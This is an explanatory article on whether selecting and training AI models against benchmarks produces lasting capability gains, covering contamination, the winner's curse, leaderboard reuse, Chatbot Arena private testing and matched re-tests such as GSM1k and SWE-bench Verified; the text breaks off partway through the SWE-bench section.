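# Does optimising AI models on benchmarks produce lasting trends in capability?

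## Benchmarks, model generations and what would count as a trend

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks might be multiple-choice questions in chemistry, faults to repair in real software, or photographs to label. AI companies run each new model through many benchmarks and use the scores to help decide which version to keep, what to train it on and whether to release it. Scores have risen for years, but researchers dispute whether these choices have made models more capable in general or mainly better at the tests in use at the time.

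The dispute involves three easily confused claims: that scores rise, that the underlying ability rises, and that the rise is predictable. Scores can rise while ability stays the same, and gains in ability can come in irregular jumps that nobody could have predicted.

### From questions to a score

The benchmark format is older than today's chatbots. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks a classic benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, the problem is to name the digit in each image. A model learns from the training images, and its accuracy on the evaluation images decides its place on the leaderboard. The dataset is split because a model could score well on the training images by memorising them.

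In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that large language models are trained on so much of the web that the people testing them no longer know or control what the training data contains.

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, illustrates how benchmark scores are produced today. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the steps. The evaluator puts each question and its options into a template with instructions on how to answer, such as giving one letter on the last line. The evaluator also sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A short program then looks for the letter in the reply and checks it against the answer key. The score is the share of questions the model got right.

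Scores vary by chance from run to run, so Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and averages the results. Answers in the wrong format get no points, which is why Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, averaged 15%, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Scores can also depend on the test settings. Anthropic reported 65% for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points.

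Coding benchmarks have more components that can affect a score. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix faults in real software, tests run the model's code to check the fix. The model also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and keeps it going through many steps. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. A jump in scores between two generations of models may therefore come partly from a better scaffold.

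### Generations and selection

A model generation is one release in a series of models, either from one developer or from the whole field. GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are generations of OpenAI's models. The frontier is the best result any model has achieved up to a given date, so a weak new release does not change it.

Between releases, developers try many variants of a model, its training data and its training method. When they keep the variants that score best on a benchmark, they are selecting on that benchmark, much as breeders select for a trait. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) matches a biological generation to one cycle of improving a model, and natural selection to the choice among existing variants. The analogy is limited because developers can design their variants with the benchmark in mind.

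A well-known example comes from image recognition. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Hardt describes how model builders searched for promising designs on CIFAR-10 and then scaled the best ones up to ImageNet, a far more demanding benchmark, so that the designs passed from one generation of models to the next.

Developers rely heavily on benchmark scores because running a benchmark is much quicker than watching customers use a product for months, and it puts rival versions through the same test. Scores also affect funding and interest in the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA, on which the best AI did no better than simple statistical methods. That result helped to dry up funding. In 2012 a neural network's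 win on ImageNet brought the money and the interest back. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) says that raising a score is expensive but the method is clear, and that the hard part is knowing which scores are worth raising.

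*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models selection by tests of AI behaviour rather than ability. Each trait has two numbers, a signal that affects the test result and a value that measures how good the trait really is for the world. Selection acts only on the signal. An AI model's probability of becoming a parent of the next generation is proportional to e^(βF), where F is its test result and β is the strictness of selection. In the simplest version, signal and value follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ.

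The same idea applies to capability. Suppose the scores and true abilities of a developer's candidate models follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A candidate whose score is s standard deviations above average has an expected ability ρ × s standard deviations above average. A candidate that scores two standard deviations above average is therefore expected to be 1.6 above average in ability if ρ is 0.8, but only 0.4 if ρ is 0.2. Much of the disagreement about benchmarks is about what happens to ρ after many rounds of selection on the same test.

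### How scores and ability come apart

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, a call centre that rewards staff for the number of calls they finish encourages them to hang up early.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks. A score is informative only while it correlates with the ability it is meant to measure. That correlation (ρ above) weakens when developers train on data that includes the test items, report results selectively or tune a model to please its raters.

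Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. The score alone cannot tell them apart. They use the word "contamination" more broadly than usual and list five routes by which answers can reach a model:

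- The question itself is in the training data.
- The training data contains the document from which someone wrote the question.
- The question asks for a prediction, and the model trained on text from after the event.
- The question is new, but the model has met so many of the same pattern that it can follow the template.
- The model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

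Keeping the test private closes only the first route on that list. Steady contamination would matter little for studying trends, because adding five points to every generation's score would leave the slope unchanged. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a worse problem, in which the apparent rate of progress differs from the real rate.

A held-out test consists of tasks that the developer could not use to train a model or to choose between versions of it. Suppose a developer never trains on a benchmark but tries 200 versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest on it. Some of that version's lead will come from luck with those particular questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting, because information about the benchmark leaks into development decisions even though no question enters the training data. The traditional statistical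 advice was to keep test sets locked away, but, as Hardt observes, machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet.

Benchmaxxing means raising a benchmark score without a matching gain in the ability it is supposed to measure. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses the term for developers who prioritise high scores while their models lag in the ability itself. Benchmaxxing needn't involve cheating and is hard to spot from outside. *AI in 2025* describes apparent progress as an unknown mixture of real capability gains, hidden contamination and benchmaxxing, among other things.

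Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares benchmarks to sensors because both work only within a certain range. A benchmark can tell models apart only within a range of capability, since its tasks are all too hard for models below that range and too easy for models above it. When the top models pass the range, the benchmark is saturated, which means their scores are so close together, usually near the maximum, that it no longer separates them.

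Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index that runs from 0 to 1. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute exp(−R²). For the sample size, they use the square root of the number of questions so that very large benchmarks do not appear less saturated than they are. On a test of 198 questions, the index is about 0.99 if the top five scores range from 94% to 95%, and about 0.15 if they range from 70% to 90%. When the top models score close together but well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation instead, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

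### Three explanations for rising scores

The optimistic answer is that repeated selection produces a directional trend, in which general capability rises over many model generations and the gains survive a change of benchmark. On this view, each round keeps designs and training methods that are useful beyond the test, and the next round builds on them. Hardt comes close to this position. He accepts the standard complaints about benchmarks, but holds that machine learning has advanced mainly through competition on leaderboards, and that anyone who accepts the progress as real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked.

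Sceptics argue that selection yields only local improvement, confined to the benchmark in use and tasks close to it, so progress has to start again when the field moves to another test. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for doubt, arguing that any benchmark is finite and specific, so it can no more stand for general ability than a museum can hold everything in the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that developers want good results on release day, so they look for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) that would help with the tests. If models also generalise poorly, he said, this could explain much of the gap between test scores and real-world performance.

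*Why machines will still not rule the world* makes the sceptical case more formally. It argues that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution of tasks, so a high score cannot by itself show how a model will do when the distribution shifts. That is correct, but models might still do well after the shift, and finding out takes other evidence.

Even sceptics can agree that a model with a high GPQA-Diamond score will handle similar science questions. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two of the group's benchmark builders, Tom Adamczewski accepts this but finds it very hard to say what counts as similar. The two answers therefore lie on a scale and differ in how far they take a gain to spread.

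A third account is that capability rises because developers use more computing power, more data and better algorithms, and that benchmarks only measure the rise. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular patterns in which a model's error on its training task falls predictably as its size, data and computing power grow together. But this account overlaps with the optimistic one, because developers often use benchmarks to judge which algorithms are better. The two accounts are clearly distinct only for raw quantities such as computing power.

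### Four checks

Four observations can help to tell these accounts apart.

| Check | Directional trend from selection | Local improvement | More computing power, data and better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains appear on held-out tests | Yes, and nearly as large as on the benchmark in use | Small, and smaller still on less similar tasks | Yes, with or without selection |
| Gains appear across unrelated benchmarks | Yes, including benchmarks that nobody targets | Only on benchmarks that developers target | Yes, in step with the growth of these inputs |
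| Gains persist when a new benchmark replaces the old one | Newer models beat older ones on the new test from the first day | Newer and older models start roughly level, and scores climb once developers target the new test | Newer models lead from the first day if they had more inputs |
| A trend fitted to earlier models predicts later ones | Yes, even across a change of benchmark | For a time on one benchmark, then it breaks | Yes, while inputs keep growing at the same rate |

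Held-out tasks may be harder than the public ones, so a lower score on them is weak evidence that a model was over-optimised for the public tasks. It is more informative to compare how much scores on both sets improve from one model generation to the next.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggests in the same podcast keeping two unrelated tests hidden, such as one of dull office work and one of video games, and watching whether models improve on both at once. He cautions that someone at a lab may have bought training tasks that happen to closely resemble one of the hidden tests. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that companies work on each domain separately and make sure every release improves in many of them, in which case scores would rise together without any general ability behind them.

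A replacement benchmark is usually harder by design, so a model can score 95% on the old test and 10% on the new one without having lost any capability. How the models rank is more informative than how high they score.

Forecasting over many generations needs a scale that can keep rising after models reach 100% on any one test. Researchers have built such scales, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete. But a successful forecast is evidence only that the rise is regular. Contamination that grew by the same amount every year would also produce a straight line, so evidence that ability itself has risen has to come from the other three checks.

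Another weakness of the table is that its second and fourth columns are nearly the same. The checks can reveal local improvement, but they are much less able to show whether a general rise came from selection or from computing power and data. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare models that had the same computing power and data but went through different amounts of selection, or see whether the trend changes when the growth of computing power does.

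## How developers select on benchmark scores, and how much of the gain is noise

AI developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model from long before it is finished until its launch. Most companies say little about these choices. Two of the fuller public accounts come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that released the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, and from Poolside, a company that builds coding models.

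### Where scores enter development

Developers first have to choose the proportions of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text in a language model's training data. Training a full-size model on every possible mixture would cost far too much, so they train small stand-ins, called proxy models, on different mixtures and compare their scores. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes searches that each used about 60 proxy models. In *Olmix* (2026), researchers built a mixture and then updated it five times as its sources changed, which took a total of 216 proxy runs with one method and 272 with another.

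This only works if small models rank the options in the same order as large ones would. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 training datasets in *Signal and Noise* and found that how often the rankings agreed depended on the benchmark. The best predictor was the spread of scores between models divided by how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. This ratio explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the small models got the order right. To get steadier scores, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, averaged over groups of related tasks and removed some of the noisiest tasks.

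Developers pick training settings in much the same way. Poolside tested design options for its smaller model on an even smaller proxy. To set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, Poolside tried six values on four model sizes with five amounts of data, then fitted a formula to the best values. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings. Post-training turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

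In reinforcement learning, developers also choose the practice tasks. *LegoEnv* (2026) trained a model from the Qwen family on 1,516 practice environments. It kept those that a "teacher" model had solved in one to six of eight attempts, plus 220 that the teacher had never solved.

Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and have to decide which to keep. Scores vary randomly from one checkpoint to the next. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Heineman and colleagues saw a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of small models. A developer who kept the highest-scoring checkpoint would mostly be selecting for luck. Poolside averaged its last 10 checkpoints instead, and the Olmo team merged two parallel training runs, then tested the results to choose a final version.

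A developer usually finishes with several candidate models, each a little better at different things, and has to choose which one to release and which results to publish. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, looked at four launches in one week of September 2026. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the companies' figures were 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. These figures don't reliably rank the models, because nobody had run all four under the same conditions. Companies tested their own model with a fresh setup and often copied their rivals' scores from leaderboards or one another's announcements. On another benchmark, AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 got 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, a gap so large that it must come mostly from the test setup.

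Choosing among finished models doesn't change any of them, so the developer can't end up with a better model than the best one it already had. If the developer instead trains a model towards the test, for example by adding practice tasks that resemble the benchmark, the model itself changes, and its score can keep rising for as long as the developer keeps adding tasks.

Some of what a model learns this way is useful elsewhere. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training on coding tasks raised scores on all six benchmarks tested, including some that looked little like the practice tasks. But the *LegoEnv* model's pass rate on separate tasks rose from 37.6% to around 40% within 40 training steps and then stalled, while its reward on the practice tasks kept climbing. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) reports that simple practice tasks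 raised reward fastest, but that harder tasks made by combining simple ones improved performance elsewhere more, so a developer who chose tasks by how fast reward rose would have chosen the less useful ones.

### The winner's curse

Even honest choosing among finished models inflates scores. Suppose that

score = capability + error

where capability is the share of questions the model would get right on an endless supply of the same kind, and error is the luck of which questions are in the test and how the model happened to answer them. For a model picked in advance, the error averages out to zero. For the model that came top it doesn't, because lucky models are more likely to come top. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

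If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly on a 500-question test, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. So if a developer tests 20 variants that are all equally good and reports the highest score, that score will be about 3.8 points too high on average, or nearly 74% instead of 70%.

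That calculation assumes independent errors, but all 20 variants answer the same 500 questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every variant's score rises by the same amount, which doesn't change their ranking. When the errors have a correlation of c, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − c). If c is 0.75, the excess halves to 1.9 points.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the excess in winning scores on real leaderboards. They drew thousands of random subsets of tasks from each benchmark, re-ranked all the models on each subset, and recorded how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded that model's score on the whole benchmark. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's full size. Because they scored every model on the same tasks in each draw, the method accounts for luck that the models share.

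SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and 173 entries. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimated the excess at 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than that excess. Each leader came first in only about 30% of the redraws, while the third-place entry came first in 26%. Across 14 benchmarks, the excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test with only 50 tasks.

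Keeping a benchmark private doesn't reduce this excess, because the luck behind it comes from the limited number of tasks. Halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks. The estimates leave out some sources of error, such as random variation between runs and any contamination. They cover public entries, not the variants that a company compares in private.

A developer can get an unbiased score for the winning candidate by testing it on questions that were not used to choose it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, do this for systems with tuned prompts. They fix a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly split a separate pool of questions in two, using one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other to score them. In their experiments with 11 open models, this sometimes changed whether the tuned version appeared to beat the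 default.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an AI of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). On the site's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested many variants privately and published only the score of the one they picked. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the separate vision leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere,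 which also competes on the site.

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company could gain this way, but they give two inconsistent accounts of the result. Their summary says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, while their main text says that testing 20 adds about 50. By the arithmetic above, the standard deviation of the variants' ratings would have to be about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second.

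*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a test on the live Chatbot Arena site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the company behind the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It estimated that the best of 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. It also said the difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped.

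The last point is correct but doesn't help LMArena much, because a company that publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from the noise in them. LMArena has the better case on the size of the effect, though. The identical copies had margins of about 20 points either way, which would mean a standard error of about 10 if these were 95% intervals. The highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would then be rated about 20 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for the best of 50 implies a standard error of about 5, which is reasonable for a larger number of votes. So luck alone seems to add 10 or 20 points here, not 100. A larger gain would require real differences in how much voters like the variants, and that gain would persist with new votes.

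The site, now called Arena, still lets companies test several unreleased variants and get the results privately, according to its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If a company then releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with lucky scores in private testing, but not with companies choosing the variant that best pleases Arena's voters, who may want different things from other users.

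Training towards the test had a much larger effect than selecting models by their scores. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena contests. They tested each on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, with an AI model as judge. The win rate against a fixed opponent, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, where the versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

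LMArena objected that ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts scored by an AI judge, is not the same as live human voting. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that ArenaHard closely matches the Arena ranking, but a match among ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena data. If human voters agreed with the AI judge, the rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal a gain of about 200 rating points, at least ten times what chance could produce.

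### How much of a lead is real

Choosing by score does find better models when there are better models to find. Animal breeders use a formula for this that works equally well for AI variants:

expected gain in capability = i × r × σ

Here i is the intensity of selection, the number of standard deviations by which the winner's score exceeds the average (1.87 for the best of 20). The correlation between score and capability is r (written as ρ in the previous section), and σ is the standard deviation of true capability among the variants.

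The table applies the formula to 20 variants on the same 500-question test, with an average score of 70% and independent errors.

| Spread of true capability (σ) | Correlation (r) | Winner's expected lead in score | Expected real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 3.8 points | 0 |
| 1 point | 0.44 | 4.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 2 points | 0.70 | 5.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 3 points | 0.83 | 6.8 points | 4.6 points |

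The real share of the lead is r², about a fifth when σ is 1 point and about two thirds when σ is 3. Choices between very different options, such as two unrelated data mixtures, are therefore likely to bring more real gain than choices between near-identical checkpoints. The size of the lead is a poor guide to which case a developer is in, because it only grows from 4.3 to 6.8 points as σ rises from 1 to 3.

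Trying more variants is an inefficient way to increase the expected gain. If σ is 1 point and the benchmark has 500 questions, going from 20 variants to 200 raises the expected gain from 0.8 to 1.2 points. Keeping 20 variants but using 2,000 questions raises it to 1.3.

In the table, however, capability means skill at this particular kind of question. If that skill has a correlation of only 0.5 with the broader ability the developer cares about, r for the broader ability is half the figure in the table, and no number of extra questions could raise it above 0.5.

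### From one round to many generations

If a developer picks the best of 20 variants in every generation, always with a fresh test of the same size, each published score is too high by a similar amount. Like steady contamination, this barely changes the slope of the trend. If anything, the published scores rise slightly too slowly, because the excess shrinks as the models improve. It falls from 3.8 points to 1.8 when they reach 95% correct, where the standard error on 500 questions is only about 1 point.

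Many of the small record gains on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 may have been luck. But luck probably inflated the first and last records of the year by similar amounts, so it explains little of the rise between them.

Inflated scores create a false trend only if the inflation grows. A developer could make it grow by trying more variants each time, but the excess rises slowly, from 3.8 points with 20 equally good variants to 5.6 with 200 and 7.0 with 2,000. Effort aimed at a particular benchmark is a more plausible cause. If a company buys more practice tasks resembling the benchmark for each new generation of models, the score can rise steadily for years while ability on other tasks rises slowly or not at all.

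Real gains continue only if developers have a supply of new variation and the score stays correlated with capability. Variants built from the same winner tend to be alike, so σ shrinks, and the gain shrinks with it, however carefully the developer chooses. New data, new training methods and more computing power make the variants differ again. With 20 variants and σ at 2 points, a correlation of 0.7 between score and capability gives 2.6 points of real gain per round, while a correlation of 0.2 gives 0.7 points, even though scores could rise just as fast in both cases.

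The assumption that each generation faces a fresh test is usually false, since developers use the same benchmarks for years. This matters because gains from luck can then accumulate over generations. A variant that wins partly because it suits those particular 500 questions can pass that advantage on to the models built from it.

### The cost of reusing a test

Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis, in which the analyst decides what to try next after seeing earlier results. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives an example from ordinary statistics, in which someone picks the variables that look promising and then runs a significance test on the same data. The test does not account for the variables they examined and dropped.

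Suppose developers score k models on a test of n items. If all the models are fixed in advance, the largest error among the scores grows only like √(log k / n). If each model can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k/n) in the worst case. On a test of 10,000 items, ignoring constant factors, going from 100 models to 1,000 raises the first figure from 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points and the second from 10 to 32. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, notes that the guarantee for the second case becomes worthless once k reaches n.

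Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how somebody could reach the worst case without any skill at all. Imagine a competition with yes-or-no questions, where the organiser keeps the answers secret but reports the score of each entry:

1. The contestant submits many sets of random answers.
2. About half of them score above 50% by luck, and the contestant keeps those.
3. For each question, the contestant takes the majority answer among the sets kept.

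Each set that beat 50% agrees with the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these advantages. The final entry therefore scores well above chance on the leaderboard, by an amount that grows like √(k/n). Blum and Hardt tried this on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 questions and got a strongly inflated score. The same entry did no better than chance on 8,000 other questions.

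Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what contestants can learn from the leaderboard. The organiser sets a margin, say one point. If an entry beats the contestant's previous best by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows its score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it shows the previous best, and the contestant learns only that the entry wasn't a clear improvement. A score between 0% and 100% can rise by a full point at most 100 times, so even someone who submits a million entries gets very little information about the secret answers.

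With a well-chosen margin, the error in the best score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On 10,000 items, again without constant factors, that is about 12 points for a thousand entries and 13 for a million, so the number of entries barely matters. Blum and Hardt also made a version that sets the margin automatically and ran it on 1,785 real entries from a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's own. The Ladder therefore did no harm in that contest, but there was little overfitting to correct.

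*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) built on the idea by adding randomness, so that the error bound shrinks with test size n as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3). On 10,000 items, that lowers it from 4.6 points to 2.5. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that a contestant with several accounts gets more information, so the organiser needs a test that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gave a more general method for reusing a test set safely. It draws on differential privacy, which adds noise to answers so that they reveal little about any single item.

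All of these remedies need an organiser who controls access to the answers. Most benchmarks for language models have no such organiser, so a developer can run the test on its own computers as often as it likes and see every score at full precision.

Still, the worst case seems to be rare. Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason is that researchers who only ask whether a new model is clearly better than the last one are in effect using the Ladder. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives another reason, that overfitting takes more attempts when each question has many possible answers. It notes that the best ImageNet models did well on newly collected images despite years of test set reuse. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence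 of serious overfitting.

That record is reassuring about repeated scoring, but it is weaker evidence about today's language models. Kaggle's contestants could submit entries and see the scores, but they couldn't see the test answers or buy thousands of practice tasks written to resemble the test.

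## Whether gains carry over to questions the models were not tuned on

Developers of language models can often do both, so researchers need a more direct check on the models' gains. They usually run a matched re-test. They write new questions in the same way as the old ones, from similar sources and at the same intended difficulty, then give both sets to the same models and compare the scores.

The new questions never match the old ones perfectly, so a drop has two possible causes:

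drop in score = inflation + extra difficulty

A model can score lower on new questions because they are harder, or because its old score was inflated by earlier exposure to the old questions or by tuning aimed at them. Extra difficulty affects models of similar strength in roughly the same way. So if one model drops 12 points and a similar one drops 3, the first model's old score was probably inflated by about 9 points more than the second's.

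### From photographs to school arithmetic

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which researchers had used to compare image models for most of a decade. They followed the original procedures closely and took photographs from the same sources. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

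The ranking of the models largely held on the new photographs, despite the large drop in scores. Each point that better models had gained on the old images went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. The drop was therefore smallest for the best models, although these came from the longest run of selection on the old test set. If years of selection had only overfitted models to the old photographs, old and new models would have scored about the same on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs rather than to reuse of the test set.

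Models could keep the same ranking on a new test even if tuning had inflated all their original scores equally. That is unlikely here because the oldest models came out before researchers had tuned much on ImageNet.

Memorisation produces a very different pattern. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved all 10 older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of 10 recent ones. Twenty problems are a small sample, but the fall from 100% to zero is far larger than any seen on ImageNet.

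The best-known matched re-test of language models is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). It compared GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems whose questions and answers are online, with GSM1k, a new set that matched it in the number of steps per solution, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems. To check the match, the researchers showed people four old questions and one new one and asked them to pick out the new one. People picked correctly in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and the difference is within the range of chance.

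The largest drop in score from GSM8k to the new questions in GSM1k was 13% in the first version of the paper and 8% in a later version. Nearly all the Mistral and Phi models, large and small, did worse on the new questions. Models at or near the frontier scored about the same on both sets.

Scores on the new problems tended to drop more for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K questions, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation. Training data that resembled GSM8K may explain some of the rest. Even the overfit models could solve many of the new problems, so an inflated score can still reflect a good deal of real skill.

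### Training close to a benchmark without copying it

The GSM1k results couldn't show which kinds of training data inflate scores. For *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues trained their own models to find out. They trained some models on synthetic data (text generated by an AI model or another program) that was close to a benchmark but contained none of its questions, and others on the test questions themselves. They repeated the comparison with models of different sizes.

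To measure the effect, they defined an Inflation Score:

Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

B is accuracy on the benchmark, and H is accuracy on a held-out set that requires the same level of ability. The subscript 1 marks the model with the extra training data, and 0 marks the same model without it. Suppose the extra data raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 70% on the benchmark, but only from 48% to 56% on the held-out set. The gap grows from 2 points to 14, so the Inflation Score is 12 points, and only 8 of the 20 points gained on the benchmark carried over. Subtracting the original gap corrects for any difference in difficulty between the two sets, which a simple re-test does not do.

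Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on synthetic data that closely resembles a benchmark can inflate scores as much as training on the test itself. A developer could therefore remove every copied question from its training data and still publish an equally inflated score.

They also rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. A question about sharing apples between children could become one about sharing bolts between machines, with the same sums in the same order. A model that had learned the arithmetic should score about as well on the new version. The models trained on benchmark-like data scored much lower, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts tied to the way GSM8K questions usually look.

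Such data is hard to filter out. A common filter converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removes training examples whose embeddings are close to that of a test question. Comparing gradients worked better but was still imperfect. A gradient is the change that training on one example would make to the model's internal settings, so two examples with similar gradients teach the model similar things even if they look different.

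An audit of 46 models with publicly downloadable weights found patterns similar to those in the experiment, so benchmark-like training data probably affects published scores too. The audit is weaker evidence about causes than the experiment, because the researchers did not control how the models were trained.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studied semantic duplicates, which are training examples that ask the same thing as a test question in different words. Training on duplicates of some questions also raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. This exposes a weakness of matched re-tests, which use new questions written to resemble the old ones. If they are too similar, scores on the new questions will be inflated too. A model trained on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K would probably also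 do well on GSM1k, which was written to match it.

Rewriting the old questions has a similar weakness. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained four models on the public wording of 100 test questions. The models scored only about 6 points higher on the original questions than on paraphrases, because training on the originals also helped with the paraphrases. A small drop on reworded questions is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test questions.

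### SWE-bench Verified from launch to withdrawal

The best-documented case of a benchmark losing its value comes from coding. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company built that benchmark with the creators of an older one, SWE-bench. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model gets a bug report or change request, along with the project's code from before anyone dealt with it, and must edit the code. The edited code must then pass hidden tests, including some that failed before the original fix and others that already passed.

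Many tasks in the older benchmark were unfair. OpenAI had three developers review each of 1,699 tasks and dropped any task in which at least one of them saw a serious problem, which removed 68%. It kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on these 500, against 16% on the original benchmark, partly because the impossible tasks had been removed and partly because the new selection was easier. OpenAI warned at the time that the internet text used to train models probably included some of the tasks.

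SWE-bench Verified scores became a standard part of model launches. The record reached 74.9% in about a year, then took another six months to reach 80.9%. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

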